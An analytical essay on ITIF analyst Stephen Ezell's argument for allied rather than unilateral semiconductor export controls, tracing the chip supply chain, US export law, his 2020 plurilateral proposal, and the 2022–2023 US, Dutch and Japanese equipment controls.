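# Stephen Ezell's case for semiconductor export controls agreed among allies

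## The chip supply chain, export control law and Ezell's early views, to 2019

Stephen Ezell is executive vice president for global innovation policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a science and technology policy think tank in Washington. His subjects include semiconductors and the export controls on them. Export controls are legal rules that ban the export of an item or technology to particular countries, users or uses, or require a licence for it. Ezell argues that these controls work best when governments coordinate them internationally, and that the United States should stop imposing chip controls alone and instead agree them with the other countries that make chips and chipmaking machines.

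That last claim is weaker than saying that only coordinated controls work. It is compatible with an American control hurting its target without any other country's help, and ITIF itself has expected at least one to do so.

Stephen Ezell came to ITIF from Peer Insight, a consulting firm he cofounded in 2003, and had earlier worked at the Nasdaq stock market, according to his ITIF staff page, *Stephen Ezell*. ITIF was founded in 2006 and describes itself as independent, nonprofit and nonpartisan. It is partly funded by the industry Ezell writes about. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors of more than $10,000, including Intel, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Texas Instruments, Infineon, Samsung, TSMC and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body. Several of these companies lose sales when Washington bars exports to China. The list covers only the latest fiscal year, so it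 does not show who paid for a report in 2019, and the big American toolmakers are not on it. Still, this funding is a reason to check ITIF's estimates of lost sales against other estimates.

### Who makes what

Engineers first design a chip's circuits with specialised software. A factory then builds the circuits on a silicon wafer, layer by layer, with machines that deposit material, print a pattern with light (lithography), etch away unneeded material and measure the result. Another plant cuts, tests and packages the chips. In *An Allied Approach to Semiconductor Leadership*, Ezell (2020) attributes about 90 percent of a chip's value to design and fabrication, split evenly between them, and the rest to the final stage.

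No country covers all of these steps. American firms such as Qualcomm, NVIDIA and AMD lead in design, and the United States is also strong in design software. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, also American, are among the main makers of factory equipment. Lithography equipment comes mostly from the Dutch firm ASML. Ezell put its market share at 62 percent in 2020, with Japan's Canon and Nikon splitting the rest. ASML had no competitor in the newest kind of lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Japan also supplies chemicals. JSR, Shin-Etsu, Sumitomo Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the printed pattern, while Ezell could find only one American maker. South Korea is strong in memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix together held 73 percent of the market for DRAM, the main type of memory chip, in early 2020, against 21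 percent for the American firm Micron. Taiwan's TSMC makes chips under contract for the companies that design them.

According to ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, companies based in the United States had 50.2 percent of world chip sales in 2023, but the country's share of production was only 12 percent in 2021, down from 37 percent in 1990. Even a single machine can contain parts from several countries. ASML's EUV machine has German lenses from Carl Zeiss, robotic arms from a Dutch supplier and a light source from Cymer, in San Diego.

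This division of labour makes it risky for one country to act alone. Suppose an American company sells deposition machines to a Chinese chip factory for $10 million each, and a Japanese company sells one that does nearly the same job. If Washington forbids the American sale and Tokyo does nothing, the factory buys the Japanese machine. China may lose a few months, but the American company loses $10 million and the research that money would have helped pay for, and its Japanese rival gains both. Economists and lawyers use the term *foreign availability* when a buyer can get a comparable item from a supplier outside the controlling country. *Backfilling* occurs when that supplier's sales replace the barred ones, as the Japanese company's do here.

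In *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Sujai Shivakumar and colleagues recount what happened when China launched a chipmaking programme called Project 909 in the 1990s. Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold China sensitive equipment while American regulators were still discussing whether to license their own firms. They also quote ASML's chief executive, who said after the American controls of October 2022 that his Chinese customers could find alternatives to American deposition tools in Japan, and to American measurement tools in Japan and the Netherlands.

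The argument does not apply to EUV equipment. A Chinese factory that could not buy it from ASML in 2019 had no other source. That made EUV equipment a chokepoint technology, meaning one with so few suppliers that a buyer cut off from them cannot soon replace it. But Washington needs allies here for a different reason than in the deposition case, because ASML is Dutch and its machines are not American exports. Washington must either persuade the Dutch government or find a rule that applies in the Netherlands.

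### How governments make the controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the widest forum for agreeing export controls. Thirty-three countries founded it in 1996, and it now has 42 members. They keep common lists of arms and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each member controls the listed items under its own law. American national security controls start from the Wassenaar list, although, as the Congressional Research Service (2019) notes, the US government has some discretion over how it applies them and to which countries. Controls agreed in a broad standing regime like this are called multilateral, while those a country imposes without matching controls elsewhere are called unilateral.

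The Wassenaar Arrangement adds an item to its control lists only if every member consents. Ezell, drawing on work by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, credits the arrangement with including the largest number of American allies and having a mandate broad enough to cover new technologies. But he criticizes the unanimity rule, the latitude members have in applying the lists, and the slow process, since a technology has often changed by the time members agree on it. The membership is also poorly suited to controlling chips. Shivakumar and colleagues note that Russia is a member and is unlikely to join any new consensus with the West, while Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members. Russia can therefore veto a control on chipmaking equipment, while Taiwan, whose government has authority over TSMC, has no vote.

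Congress rewrote American export control law in August 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act. The Act gave a permanent legal basis to the dual-use regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, writes and enforces. Section 4817 added a requirement that the government keep identifying "emerging" and "foundational" technologies that are essential to national security and that no multilateral regime yet lists. BIS took "emerging" to mean technologies that are not yet mature and "foundational" to mean mature ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, once officials identify such a technology, exporters need a licence at least for countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

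A section 4817 control is therefore unilateral at first, because by definition it covers something that no regime lists. Yet in section 4811(5) of the same Act, Congress declared, "Export controls that are multilateral are most effective." Ezell cites this statement, and his own wording is nearly the same. In the U.S. Code's *Sec. 4817*, Congress also required officials to consider how far a technology has developed in foreign countries.

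The two halves of the law are consistent if the unilateral control is a stopgap. The law firm Akin Gump (2018) traced section 4817 to a 2012 BIS procedure, under which the agency could control an unlisted item at once and then try to persuade its regime partners to do the same within three years. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), which advises Congress, describes the 2012 control as temporary but renewable each year while the departments arrange for multilateral control. This approach is weak because allies have no duty to adopt the control, and their firms can sell the item until they do. Ezell later proposed the reverse order, in which allies agree before controls are imposed.

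Washington can also restrict foreign suppliers without their governments' consent. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. For example, if a Taiwanese factory uses American machines to make a chip for a Chinese customer, and the chip falls under the rule, the factory needs an American licence to ship it, even though the chip never enters the United States. The United States relied on several versions of the rule in October 2022. *Freeze in Place* (2022), by the research firm Rhodium Group, lists one that covered 28 supercomputing organisations.

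A control can be unilateral in law and still cut off much of the foreign supply, so the contrast between acting alone and acting with allies is not a simple one. But such a control reaches only foreign products with American content. Shivakumar and colleagues warn that Japanese, Korean and European companies may "design out" American technology and replace it with foreign equivalents. If they do, the control will no longer cover their products, and their American suppliers will lose customers outside China.

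### Ezell's writing before 2020

Ezell had raised the worry that export controls speed up the target country's own industry by April 2016, in a report on supercomputers that he wrote with Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president. Their example in ITIF (2016) was the Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine then the fastest in the world. They wrote that China's National University of Defense Technology was developing its own accelerator chip for it, in part because of American export rules. The same report also describes a national chip plan under which Beijing meant to halve imports of American semiconductors in ten years and end them in twenty. China therefore wanted such a chip anyway, and the controls may mainly have affected when it got one.

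The case for working with allies began a year later, in trade policy. In ITIF's *Stopping China’s Mercantilism* (2017), Atkinson, Nigel Cory and Ezell proposed a doctrine of "constructive, alliance-backed confrontation" to counter what ITIF calls innovation mercantilism: subsidies, forced technology transfer, theft of intellectual property and similar practices by which a government builds up its advanced industries at other countries' expense. They argued that the United States might have been able to act alone in the first years of the Obama administration, but that the time for this had passed because China had become less dependent on the American economy. They wanted a coalition with Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

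That list omits Taiwan. The recommendations in the paper's summary range from more cases at the World Trade Organization to tighter screening of Chinese investment, but do not include export controls. The closest is a requirement to notify the government, in confidence, of technology licences to China. The reasoning also differed from the case for export controls. The 2017 paper assessed how much pressure the United States could put on China as a trading partner. The strength of an export control depends on who else sells the item, so a country's leverage as a trading partner is not a reliable guide to it.

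ITIF took up that second question when BIS asked for comments on 14 categories of possible emerging technology. ITIF (2018) told the agency to consider how far the target country could get a technology at home or from other nations, as well as its military value and the form in which it would be transferred. ITIF argued that for much of the period after 1945, the United States could afford to restrict exports because few others could sell the same things and its lead was large enough to absorb the lost business, but that "those days are rapidly ending, if not already gone." Consistent with this, CNAS (2020) reports that the American share of world research and development fell from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent. That share measures general capacity, though, and gives little evidence of whether anyone can replace a particular machine.

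Other commenters in the same rulemaking started from China's conduct. CSIS's *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* argues that assumptions behind the older policy stopped being valid with the rise of Xi Jinping, and that stronger export controls should reinforce the new limits on Chinese investment. Someone who takes that view may accept a good deal of lost business to slow China down.

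In May 2019, ITIF published *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy*, with Ezell as lead author and the research assistant Caleb Foote as co-author. They assumed that new controls on the emerging technologies BIS was considering would cut exports from the affected industries by 5, 10 or 20 percent. American firms would then lose $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in export sales over five years, threatening 18,000 to 74,000 jobs.

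Both figures imply about $280 billion of exports over the five years, multiplied by an assumed cut of 5 percent for the low figure and 20 percent for the high one. The estimate is a useful indication of what is at stake, but it is not a forecast, because the size of the cut is in dispute. It also supports the case for working with allies less than it may seem to, because an American firm loses the sale whether the United States acts alone or Japan and the Netherlands join in. Coordination keeps a rival from taking the business, which matters a great deal later on, but it does not restore the American firm's revenue. The estimate more directly supports narrow controls, and the report did call for limits only on products that give a "specific, identifiable, and qualitative military advantage", with none on established technologies.

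The concern had a precedent in commercial communications satellites, which Congress put under export controls in 1998. The American market share then dropped by 19 percent, according to ITIF research cited in CSIS's *The Unintended Impacts of the U.S. Export Control Regime on U.S. Innovation*, and ITIF attributed $2.4 billion in lost sales between 2003 and 2006 directly to the restrictions. Section 4817 had a milder start. In the same month as Ezell's report, BIS added five emerging technologies to its controls, including a type of microwave transistor and post-quantum cryptographic algorithms. The regime partners had already agreed to all five, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Imposes Controls on Five Types of ‘Emerging Technologies’* (2019). By Ezell's account, BIS had still not proposed any unilateral controls under the section as of July 2020.

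ITIF's claims about the need for coordination varied in strength. The report's summary calls coordinated international action "necessary for any export control regime to be effective", but in the press release, ITIF (2019) called a multilateral approach "preferable". By 2020 Ezell had settled on "most successful", which is the claim the evidence supports, as ITIF's reaction to the Huawei ban shows. The Trump administration had just put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, under strict export controls, and ITIF's *Why Limiting U.S. Tech Exports to Chinese Companies Like Huawei* (2019) predicted that "non-U.S. firms and products will fill the vacuum". Only about $11 billion of the $70 billion that Huawei spent on components in 2018 had gone to American firms. But in the same article, ITIF thought unilateral controls were likely to significantly set back Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory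 chip company that Washington had cut off from American suppliers, including toolmakers, in October 2018.

In his best-known remark from these months, Ezell told Bloomberg in May 2019 that the administration had to recognise that policies like export controls are "not an unalloyed good", as ITIF quotes him. He thought it would do better to identify the next generation of advanced technologies and work out what producing them in the United States would take. He did not mention allies, and did not set out which countries should agree chip controls with Washington, or how, until September 2020.

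## Ezell's 2020 proposal for an allied chip strategy

ITIF published *An Allied Approach to Semiconductor Leadership* on 17 September 2020. Ezell gives export controls only about four of its 44 pages. He mainly argues that chips have become too expensive and complicated for any country to make entirely alone, so the United States and friendly governments should cooperate on research, technical standards, the protection of technology, and trade. In the press release, ITIF (2020) quotes him saying that self-sufficiency "cannot and should not be the goal in this sector". He meant this for the United States and the European Union as well as China. The EU had begun to talk of "digital sovereignty", and he wanted it to focus on the allies' collective strength instead.

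### When Washington should control a technology

Ezell repeats several principles from his 2019 report with Foote. One is that BIS should update its controls as the world market changes, so that American firms can sell anything technically comparable to what foreign competitors already offer. He again uses supercomputing as his example. Chinese companies could by then make the parts that link processors in machines approaching 100 petaflops, or a hundred quadrillion calculations a second, so barring the export of similar American parts was unlikely to achieve much.

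Ezell then adds a stricter rule for emerging technologies, under which the government should control one only as long as the United States is the only place that develops and sells it. He takes this rule from comments that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, sent to BIS in January 2019.

Section 4817 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, is looser than Ezell's rule because it does not limit controls to technologies available only from American companies. The State Department must propose that the relevant multilateral regime add each technology to its control list. If the regime has not done so after three years, the responsible agency decides whether national security justifies keeping the unilateral control. Suppose only one company, an American one, sells a new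 type of etching machine, and two years later a South Korean company brings out an equivalent. Ezell's rule would require BIS to lift the American control, but section 4817 allows it to stay in place.

A third possibility is that South Korea adopts the control too. Read literally, Ezell's rule excludes this, because it stops BIS from controlling as "emerging" anything an ally also makes. Yet allied controls are most useful for those items. The obvious fix is to apply the test to the whole group of allies and keep a control for as long as nobody outside the group sells an equivalent. Ezell does not write this, but the regime he proposes on the next page makes little sense without it.

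### The proposed regime

Kevin Wolf suggested the idea to Ezell in a phone call in July 2020. Wolf was a partner at Akin Gump and had been the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, at BIS, according to ITIF's *Kevin Wolf*. CoCom, an informal committee of the United States and 16 allies, was a Cold War precedent. Its members reviewed common lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and coordinated their licensing, according to Just Security.

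Ezell wants the United States to "eschew" unilateral controls and instead agree on controls with like-minded countries that make chips, such as Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, this group includes Taiwan and excludes Russia. Controls agreed among a small group of supplier countries are called plurilateral.

The governments would start by forming a shared view of the threats that the chip industry faces from companies in non-market economies and of the pace at which chip technology is changing. Working groups outside the Wassenaar structure would then describe the technologies and related items that need new controls. Ezell wants the list to be narrow and specific.

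The members would also need common licensing policies, because two governments can have the same control list and still treat the same sale differently. If Japan grants licences that the United States refuses, Japanese companies can still make the sales that American companies cannot.

Most of the proposed members would have to change their laws first. Ezell writes that Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had built their export control laws around the regimes of the 1990s and lacked authority for controls outside those regimes or controls aimed at a particular use or user. Such a government can require a licence for a machine on the Wassenaar list but cannot stop an unlisted machine from going to a factory that supplies an army. Ezell also cites Noah Barkin of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who found that the EU had only a weak mandate on export controls.

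Wolf and Weinstein recall in *COCOM's daughter* that earlier American administrations met the same obstacle, making no progress on new types of control because allies insisted that their laws covered little beyond the regime lists. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, Wolf later extended the list of requirements to include powers over services, more resources for licensing and enforcement agencies, and better coordination within and between governments. The problem has lasted into the second Trump administration, when CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* still treats solving it as necessary for American strategy to succeed.

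Ezell asks Congress to expand the State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security programme (EXBS) to help allies modernise their export controls. The programme identifies gaps in partner countries' rules and institutions and provides technical help, traditionally to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Ezell wants it to also teach officials how to evaluate advanced technologies. This training could help a ministry that is short of engineers, but it cannot give the ministry legal powers that parliament has not granted or give the country a reason to forgo sales.

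Ezell wanted Washington to introduce the plan at the September 2020 conference on Multilateral Action on Sensitive Technologies (MAST), a process in which 15 advanced industrial countries, many of them European, discussed technology transfer. American officials had already met a similar group in Vienna in December 2019 to propose "sprint groups", which would examine possible controls on priority technologies in three-month rounds. But ITIF published the report two days after Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, opened the 2020 conference. In his speech, *Technology Transfer Diplomacy and the Challenge of Our Times* (2020), Ford described MAST as a forum where countries "compare experiences and improve coordination", a much more limited task than negotiating a list.

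Ezell does not say how the group would make decisions. If it required unanimity, as the Wassenaar Arrangement does, any of the seven governments could block a control. Seven friendly governments should agree more easily than Wassenaar's 42 members, which include Russia, but each would have its own companies' sales to protect.

### How much of the market the group covers

Ezell reports shares of world chip sales in 2019 according to where the seller has its headquarters. American companies had 47 percent, South Korean 19, Japanese 10, European 10, Taiwanese 6, Chinese 5 and others 3. He does not add up the members' shares, but the sum is a good argument for his choice:

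47 + 19 + 10 + 10 + 6 = 92 percent

When the United States acts alone, its ordinary export controls don't cover companies with 53 percent of world chip sales. If the partners join, that share falls to 8 percent, including 5 points from Chinese companies. The partners' companies therefore make 45/53, or 85 percent, of non-American sales. So for chips in general, most of the companies that could replace the sales blocked by an American control are in countries Ezell wants in the group.

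The 92 percent is slightly too high because "Europe" includes more than the three European countries he names. He lists STMicroelectronics as Swiss, with sales of about $9.5 billion in an industry he puts at $470 billion. Excluding it lowers the group's share to about 90 percent.

A larger problem is that governments control particular items, and total sales are a poor guide to who can supply any one of them. The table compares the total with three narrower markets. The figure for advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it, comes from Ezell's (2022) comments to the Commerce Department, and the others come from his 2020 report.

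| Market | United States | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| All chips, by sales, 2019 | 47% | 90–92% |
| DRAM memory chips, by sales, early 2020 | 21% | 94% |
| Logic chips below 10 nanometres, by place of manufacture, 2019 | 0% | 100% |
| Lithography machines, 2020 | 0% | 100% |

The case for working with allies is stronger in these three markets than it appears from the total, because the American share is small or zero. The table also shows that a control may need far fewer than seven governments. The Netherlands and Japan are enough for lithography machines, and Taiwan and South Korea are enough for the most advanced logic chips.

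For older kinds of chip, the total is too optimistic, because the most likely replacement supplier is a Chinese company. Ezell reports that China was funding more than 60 new chip factories and that forecasters expected its share of world chip manufacturing to rise from 17 percent in 2019 to 28 percent by 2030. An agreement among foreign suppliers cannot prevent Chinese companies from supplying these chips instead.

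### Japan's controls on South Korea

Two of the proposed members had recently fallen out over export controls. In the summer of 2019, during a dispute rooted in the Second World War, Japan took South Korea off its "white list" of countries that get preferential treatment in export licensing. Ezell writes that this potentially exposed more than 1,100 products to closer scrutiny. South Korea worried most about hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and photoresists, for which its chipmakers depended heavily on Japanese suppliers.

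Japan kept approving exports of the chemicals in reasonable time, but South Korean chipmakers began to look for other suppliers. In July 2020, their government announced more than 5 trillion won ($4.1 billion) of investment in materials, parts and equipment. Ezell also cites a prediction in a US International Trade Commission paper that the dispute would give China another reason to pursue self-sufficiency. He concludes that allies damage their own chip industries when they restrict each other's readily available products, and that they need to align their controls.

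That seems right, but the episode also counts against part of his case. South Korea feared losing its supplier and reacted before it had lost much. China can react the same way to a control that seven countries impose together, and it has more money to spend. Coordination does not weaken the customer's incentive to build its own industry, and may strengthen it, since the customer has nobody else to buy from.

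### The rest of the programme

Ezell makes other proposals alongside the controls but says little about how they fit together. Some would make the controls harder to get around. A Chinese company that cannot buy a machine may try to buy the firm that makes it, so he wants allies to align their screening of foreign investment. Chinese businesses had made at least $56.8 billion of technology investments abroad since 2014, and 65 percent of that went to countries other than the United States, where American screening does not apply. To reward cooperation, he also suggests exempting investors from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Japan and South Korea from some American filing requirements, an exemption that investors from Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom already had.

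Theft is another way around export controls. In 2016 an engineer at TSMC stole trade secrets that he meant to sell to a state-owned chipmaker in Shanghai. Ezell wants allies to keep a joint list of companies and people who have stolen technology or tried to, and to restrict them from competing in allied markets. Governments would share information about economic espionage through a network modelled on the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

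Ezell's research proposals could make up for some of the income that chipmakers lose to export controls. Chipmakers pay for each generation of technology with profits from the last, so lost sales now can mean weaker products later. Ezell wants governments to spend more on precompetitive research, which addresses shared problems before companies start competing to sell the results. In 2019, the US government spent $1.7 billion on research specific to semiconductors, while American companies spent about $40 billion. He would open American research institutes to companies from allied countries that operate in the United States, if their governments let American companies into similar programmes.

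He also proposes that allies jointly fund "moonshots", ambitious ten-year projects, and share the resulting intellectual property in proportion to each country's contribution, adjusted for the size of its economy. One candidate is to make chip design much cheaper. A company representative told him that a new design can take 2,000 people up to two years, and that the industry should try to cut both numbers by a factor of ten, which would reduce the work from at most 4,000 person-years to 40.

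Allied companies could also gain defence business. The Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme accredits suppliers that can make chips securely for military use, and was already open to firms from the Five Eyes countries. Ezell wants to admit firms from more allies, again on reciprocal terms. He also wants to expand the 1996 Information Technology Agreement, whose members charge no tariffs on hundreds of technology products. Larger open markets would help chipmakers recover their costs.

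The most drastic idea is a Global Strategic Supply Chain Alliance, whose members would build supply chains for certain goods among themselves and keep out similar goods from non-members. Ezell, who prefers open trade, borrows the idea from a paper by Paul Murphy and Paul Sullivan and treats it as a fallback in case some country tries to corner the supply of a key input.

Ezell does not propose a bargain in which allies give up some sales to China in return for research funding, defence contracts and easier investment, though his proposals could form the basis of one. He makes access to research depend on reciprocal access, not on adopting the controls, so a government could take the benefits and keep selling to China. He also does not estimate what the controls would cost Japanese or Dutch companies, which makes it hard to judge whether the benefits would be enough.

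### The 2021 article with Jeffrey Bean

Eight months later, Ezell and Jeffrey Bean, an analyst of technology and geopolitics, published *When the Chips Are Down* on the website War on the Rocks. Bean and Ezell (2021) made the proposal more concrete by moving the focus from chips to the tools for making them. They identified the narrowest chokepoint as the design software and the etching, deposition and EUV equipment that advanced chips require, particularly those at 7 nanometres and below. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled this chokepoint. Bean and Ezell called for a "minilateral" arrangement to block the transfer of this equipment to China.

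They thought it would be harder to go through Wassenaar, partly because it "does not include most of the relevant partner countries". That claim is wrong, because all three toolmaking countries are members, as are all of the seven in Ezell's 2020 plan except Taiwan. Wassenaar's unanimity rule is a much better reason to work outside it.

Bean and Ezell wrote that even with a block on tools, Chinese companies could still design advanced chips and have foreign factories make them. But Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC, a state-backed contract chipmaker, would find it much harder to produce advanced chips quickly and cheaply in large numbers. American, Japanese and European toolmakers would lose sales. They also noted that the machines work less well without the toolmakers' know-how and support, which suggests that a control on servicing could affect equipment China already owns.

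They suggested pooling research funds with partners such as the "T-12" democracies, which include India, Israel and Finland but neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan. The Netherlands would bear much of the cost of export controls on chipmaking tools but would not belong to the group they gave as an example for sharing research.

### Security tools and economic aims

Ezell warns of "systemic risk" in using national security tools such as export controls to reach economic and trade goals, because other countries may respond in kind. ITIF made a similar complaint on the page for its 2020 panel *Controlling U.S. Tech Exports to China*, at which Wolf spoke: the Trump administration was using controls to hold back Chinese technology in many fields with little or no military use. Yet the threat that Ezell asks allies to define is itself economic, since it comes from companies in non-market economies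 that do not compete on market terms. A subsidised Chinese memory company that undercuts Micron and Samsung harms them even if its chips are never used in weapons.

Ezell might answer that the two threats are hard to separate in China. He explains that Congress widened American controls partly because of "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of developing advanced technology jointly for military and civilian use, which makes it impossible to know how a buyer will use an export. But if that uncertainty is enough to justify a control, it justifies one on nearly any advanced product, and the warning excludes very little. Perhaps he meant the shared view of threats to guide subsidy rules and investment screening instead. That would be more consistent, although he mentions the shared view in the paragraph that sets up the control regime.

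Allies would distinguish between controls meant for security and controls meant to protect industry. A Dutch minister may accept that ASML should lose a sale because the machine would help China build missiles, but refuse if the purpose is to protect American chipmakers from cheap competition. South Korea separates the two purposes in its law. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2022), Seoul has often stopped companies from transferring technology to China to protect Korean competitiveness, even without a direct link to security. But it does so under a law that is outside its export control system and does not cover direct sales of goods or software. SIA adds that many partners do not share American concerns about particular countries. A purely military definition of the threat would be easier to agree on, though it would produce a shorter list of controlled items.

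### Technologies that only the United States has

Ezell's rejection of unilateral controls is harder to reconcile with his exclusivity rule. If only the United States has a technology, no foreign company can supply it instead, so the main objection to acting alone disappears and the rejection would need other grounds.

Export controls reduce the income available for research, a drawback ITIF stressed in 2019, and they spur the target country's own industry. Plurilateral controls have both drawbacks too, so neither is a reason to prefer them to unilateral ones.

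There are better reasons to seek allied agreement. An exclusive position rarely lasts, and if the next supplier is likely to be Japanese, the United States would be wise to ask Japan for a matching control before that company has Chinese customers to lose. Unilateral rules can also treat allied companies unfairly. Bean and Ezell point out that Intel and AMD got American licences in September 2020 to keep selling chips to Huawei. Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese companies had to follow the same American rule but might lack the influence in Washington to get a licence. An ally whose companies have been treated this way has less reason to cooperate next time. Bean and Ezell also argue that allied support makes controls more durable, which is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it.

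These are reasons to prefer allied controls and to begin talks early, but they do not show that a unilateral control would fail if only the United States had the technology. Ezell's wording was milder in 2021, when he and Bean called the restrictions on Huawei's chip supply "a decisive step" and criticised unilateral controls that were "overly broad". On that view, Washington could impose a narrow control on such a technology and use the time before a competitor appears to persuade its allies to join.

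## The US rules of 2022 and 2023 compared with Ezell's proposal

The United States took roughly this course with chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. Gregory Allen and Emily Benson write in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* that BIS restricted 11 types of advanced machine that day, none of which had a foreign substitute. The Biden administration then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own toolmakers. But the October rule covered far more than the 11 types of machine, and BIS called the new controls unilateral.

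### The rule of October 2022

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. Because of China's military-civil fusion, BIS controlled the most capable products even when the exporter did not know their exact use.

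A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The data rate matters because developers train large AI models on many chips at once. To calculate the score, an exporter multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processed. A chip that performed 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scored 4,800. BIS would presume that it should refuse most applications.

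The rule controlled equipment in two ways. The 11 listed types of machine needed a licence for any buyer in China. Other American goods, including ordinary chipmaking machines, needed one only if they were going to a factory that made advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) defines these as logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres and below with three-dimensional transistors, DRAM of 18 nanometres or less, and flash storage chips with at least 128 layers. BIS would apply a presumption of refusal to Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned ones case by case.

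Allen and Benson give the example of SMIC, whose 14-nanometre plants could no longer buy either listed or ordinary machines from American suppliers. Its 28-nanometre plants could still buy the ordinary ones. China could therefore go on making older chips in factories that did not also try to make advanced ones.

The rule also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before shipping or servicing equipment that would help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if the equipment was foreign and had no American content. For example, an American engineer at a Japanese toolmaker could not repair the company's machines at SMIC's 14-nanometre plant without a US licence. Bean and Ezell had pointed out in 2021 that such machines depend heavily on their makers' support.

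To control goods made abroad, BIS wrote two new versions of the foreign direct product rule and expanded a third, which applied to 28 Chinese organisations. One new version covered advanced chips going anywhere in China. The other covered goods for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems that could perform at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations a second within a set volume. BIS explained that companies outside the United States make many supercomputer parts with American technology, so ordinary export controls would not have stopped them.

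BIS did not use section 4817, the part of the 2018 law meant for emerging technologies, because that would have required it to take public comments first. The equipment controls took effect the same day they were announced. The agency promised to replace its unilateral controls if a multilateral regime adopted equivalent ones, and said in its press release that it had "briefed and consulted with close allies and partners". Ezell's plan would instead require the allies to agree on the list before anyone imposed it.

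### How the allies came in

Allen and Benson give two reasons why Washington moved first. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, and the administration wanted to show its allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it would not bear itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security later defended its haste on similar grounds in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

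Allen and Benson call the decision a diplomatic gamble. They estimate that China, working alone, would have needed decades to replace the American machines, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Toolmakers in those countries had seen little reason to spend billions of dollars competing with dominant American firms. If they had the Chinese market to themselves, the investment might be profitable, and they could later use the new products to take business from American firms elsewhere.

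In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached what some officials preferred to call an "understanding". They kept the terms secret, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. According to Allen and Benson's sources, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to prevent backfilling and to restrict advanced lithography machines. Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99 percent of sales of the main types of these machines in 2019. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 kinds of equipment. The Dutch controls followed in September and covered some deposition tools and the more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print through a thin layer of water and are one generation older than EUV. Neither government named China as the target.

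The Dutch still needed a legal basis for controls on anything other than EUV machines, the only ones they could control under the Wassenaar list. Russia had made clear it would veto changes to that list, and an EU-wide control needed the consent of every member state. Allen and Benson expected the Dutch government to rely on an EU provision about weapons of mass destruction, and suggest that BIS emphasised nuclear weapons partly for this reason. The government instead used a provision of the same regulation under which a member state can control unlisted goods for public security. It therefore had more authority than Ezell suggested in his 2020 report.

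Taiwan publicly agreed to support enforcement of the American foreign direct product rule, which mattered because of TSMC. South Korea did not join the understanding. BIS gave Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep buying American equipment for their factories in China. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, said in February 2023 that Washington would probably cap how advanced those factories could become. Allen and Benson thought South Korea and Germany, which makes key components for the machines, still needed to join.

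### Was it right to move first?

Allen and Benson conclude that the gamble of acting first succeeded. The understanding came within four months of the American rule, and both allies had controls in force within eleven. Whether Washington could have got the same result by negotiating first is less certain. The Dutch government had stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019, even though American companies gave up no comparable sales, since none of them made the machines. But that decision covered one type of machine from one company, and the 2023 controls covered many more products.

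The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 responses to its 2022 rule, and many objected that it had acted alone. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarises the complaints about equipment. Commenters argued that Congress had stated a preference for multilateral controls, that foreign goods would undercut American ones, and that customers were already starting to avoid American components. BIS replied that the danger was urgent and that it was acting "in anticipation of formal multilateral regime adoption". Russia's veto made adoption through the Wassenaar Arrangement very unlikely, so the Dutch and Japanese controls are a better defence of what BIS did.

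The risk of backfilling was lower for the 11 listed types of equipment than for ordinary machines. Foreign rivals would have needed years to develop substitutes for the listed types, so a gap of nine or eleven months did little harm. But they could already supply some of the ordinary machines that American firms could no longer sell to advanced factories. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness*, posted on 12 October 2023, gives the example of chip-testing equipment, which American companies could not sell but Japanese companies could. China also already had some capability of its own.

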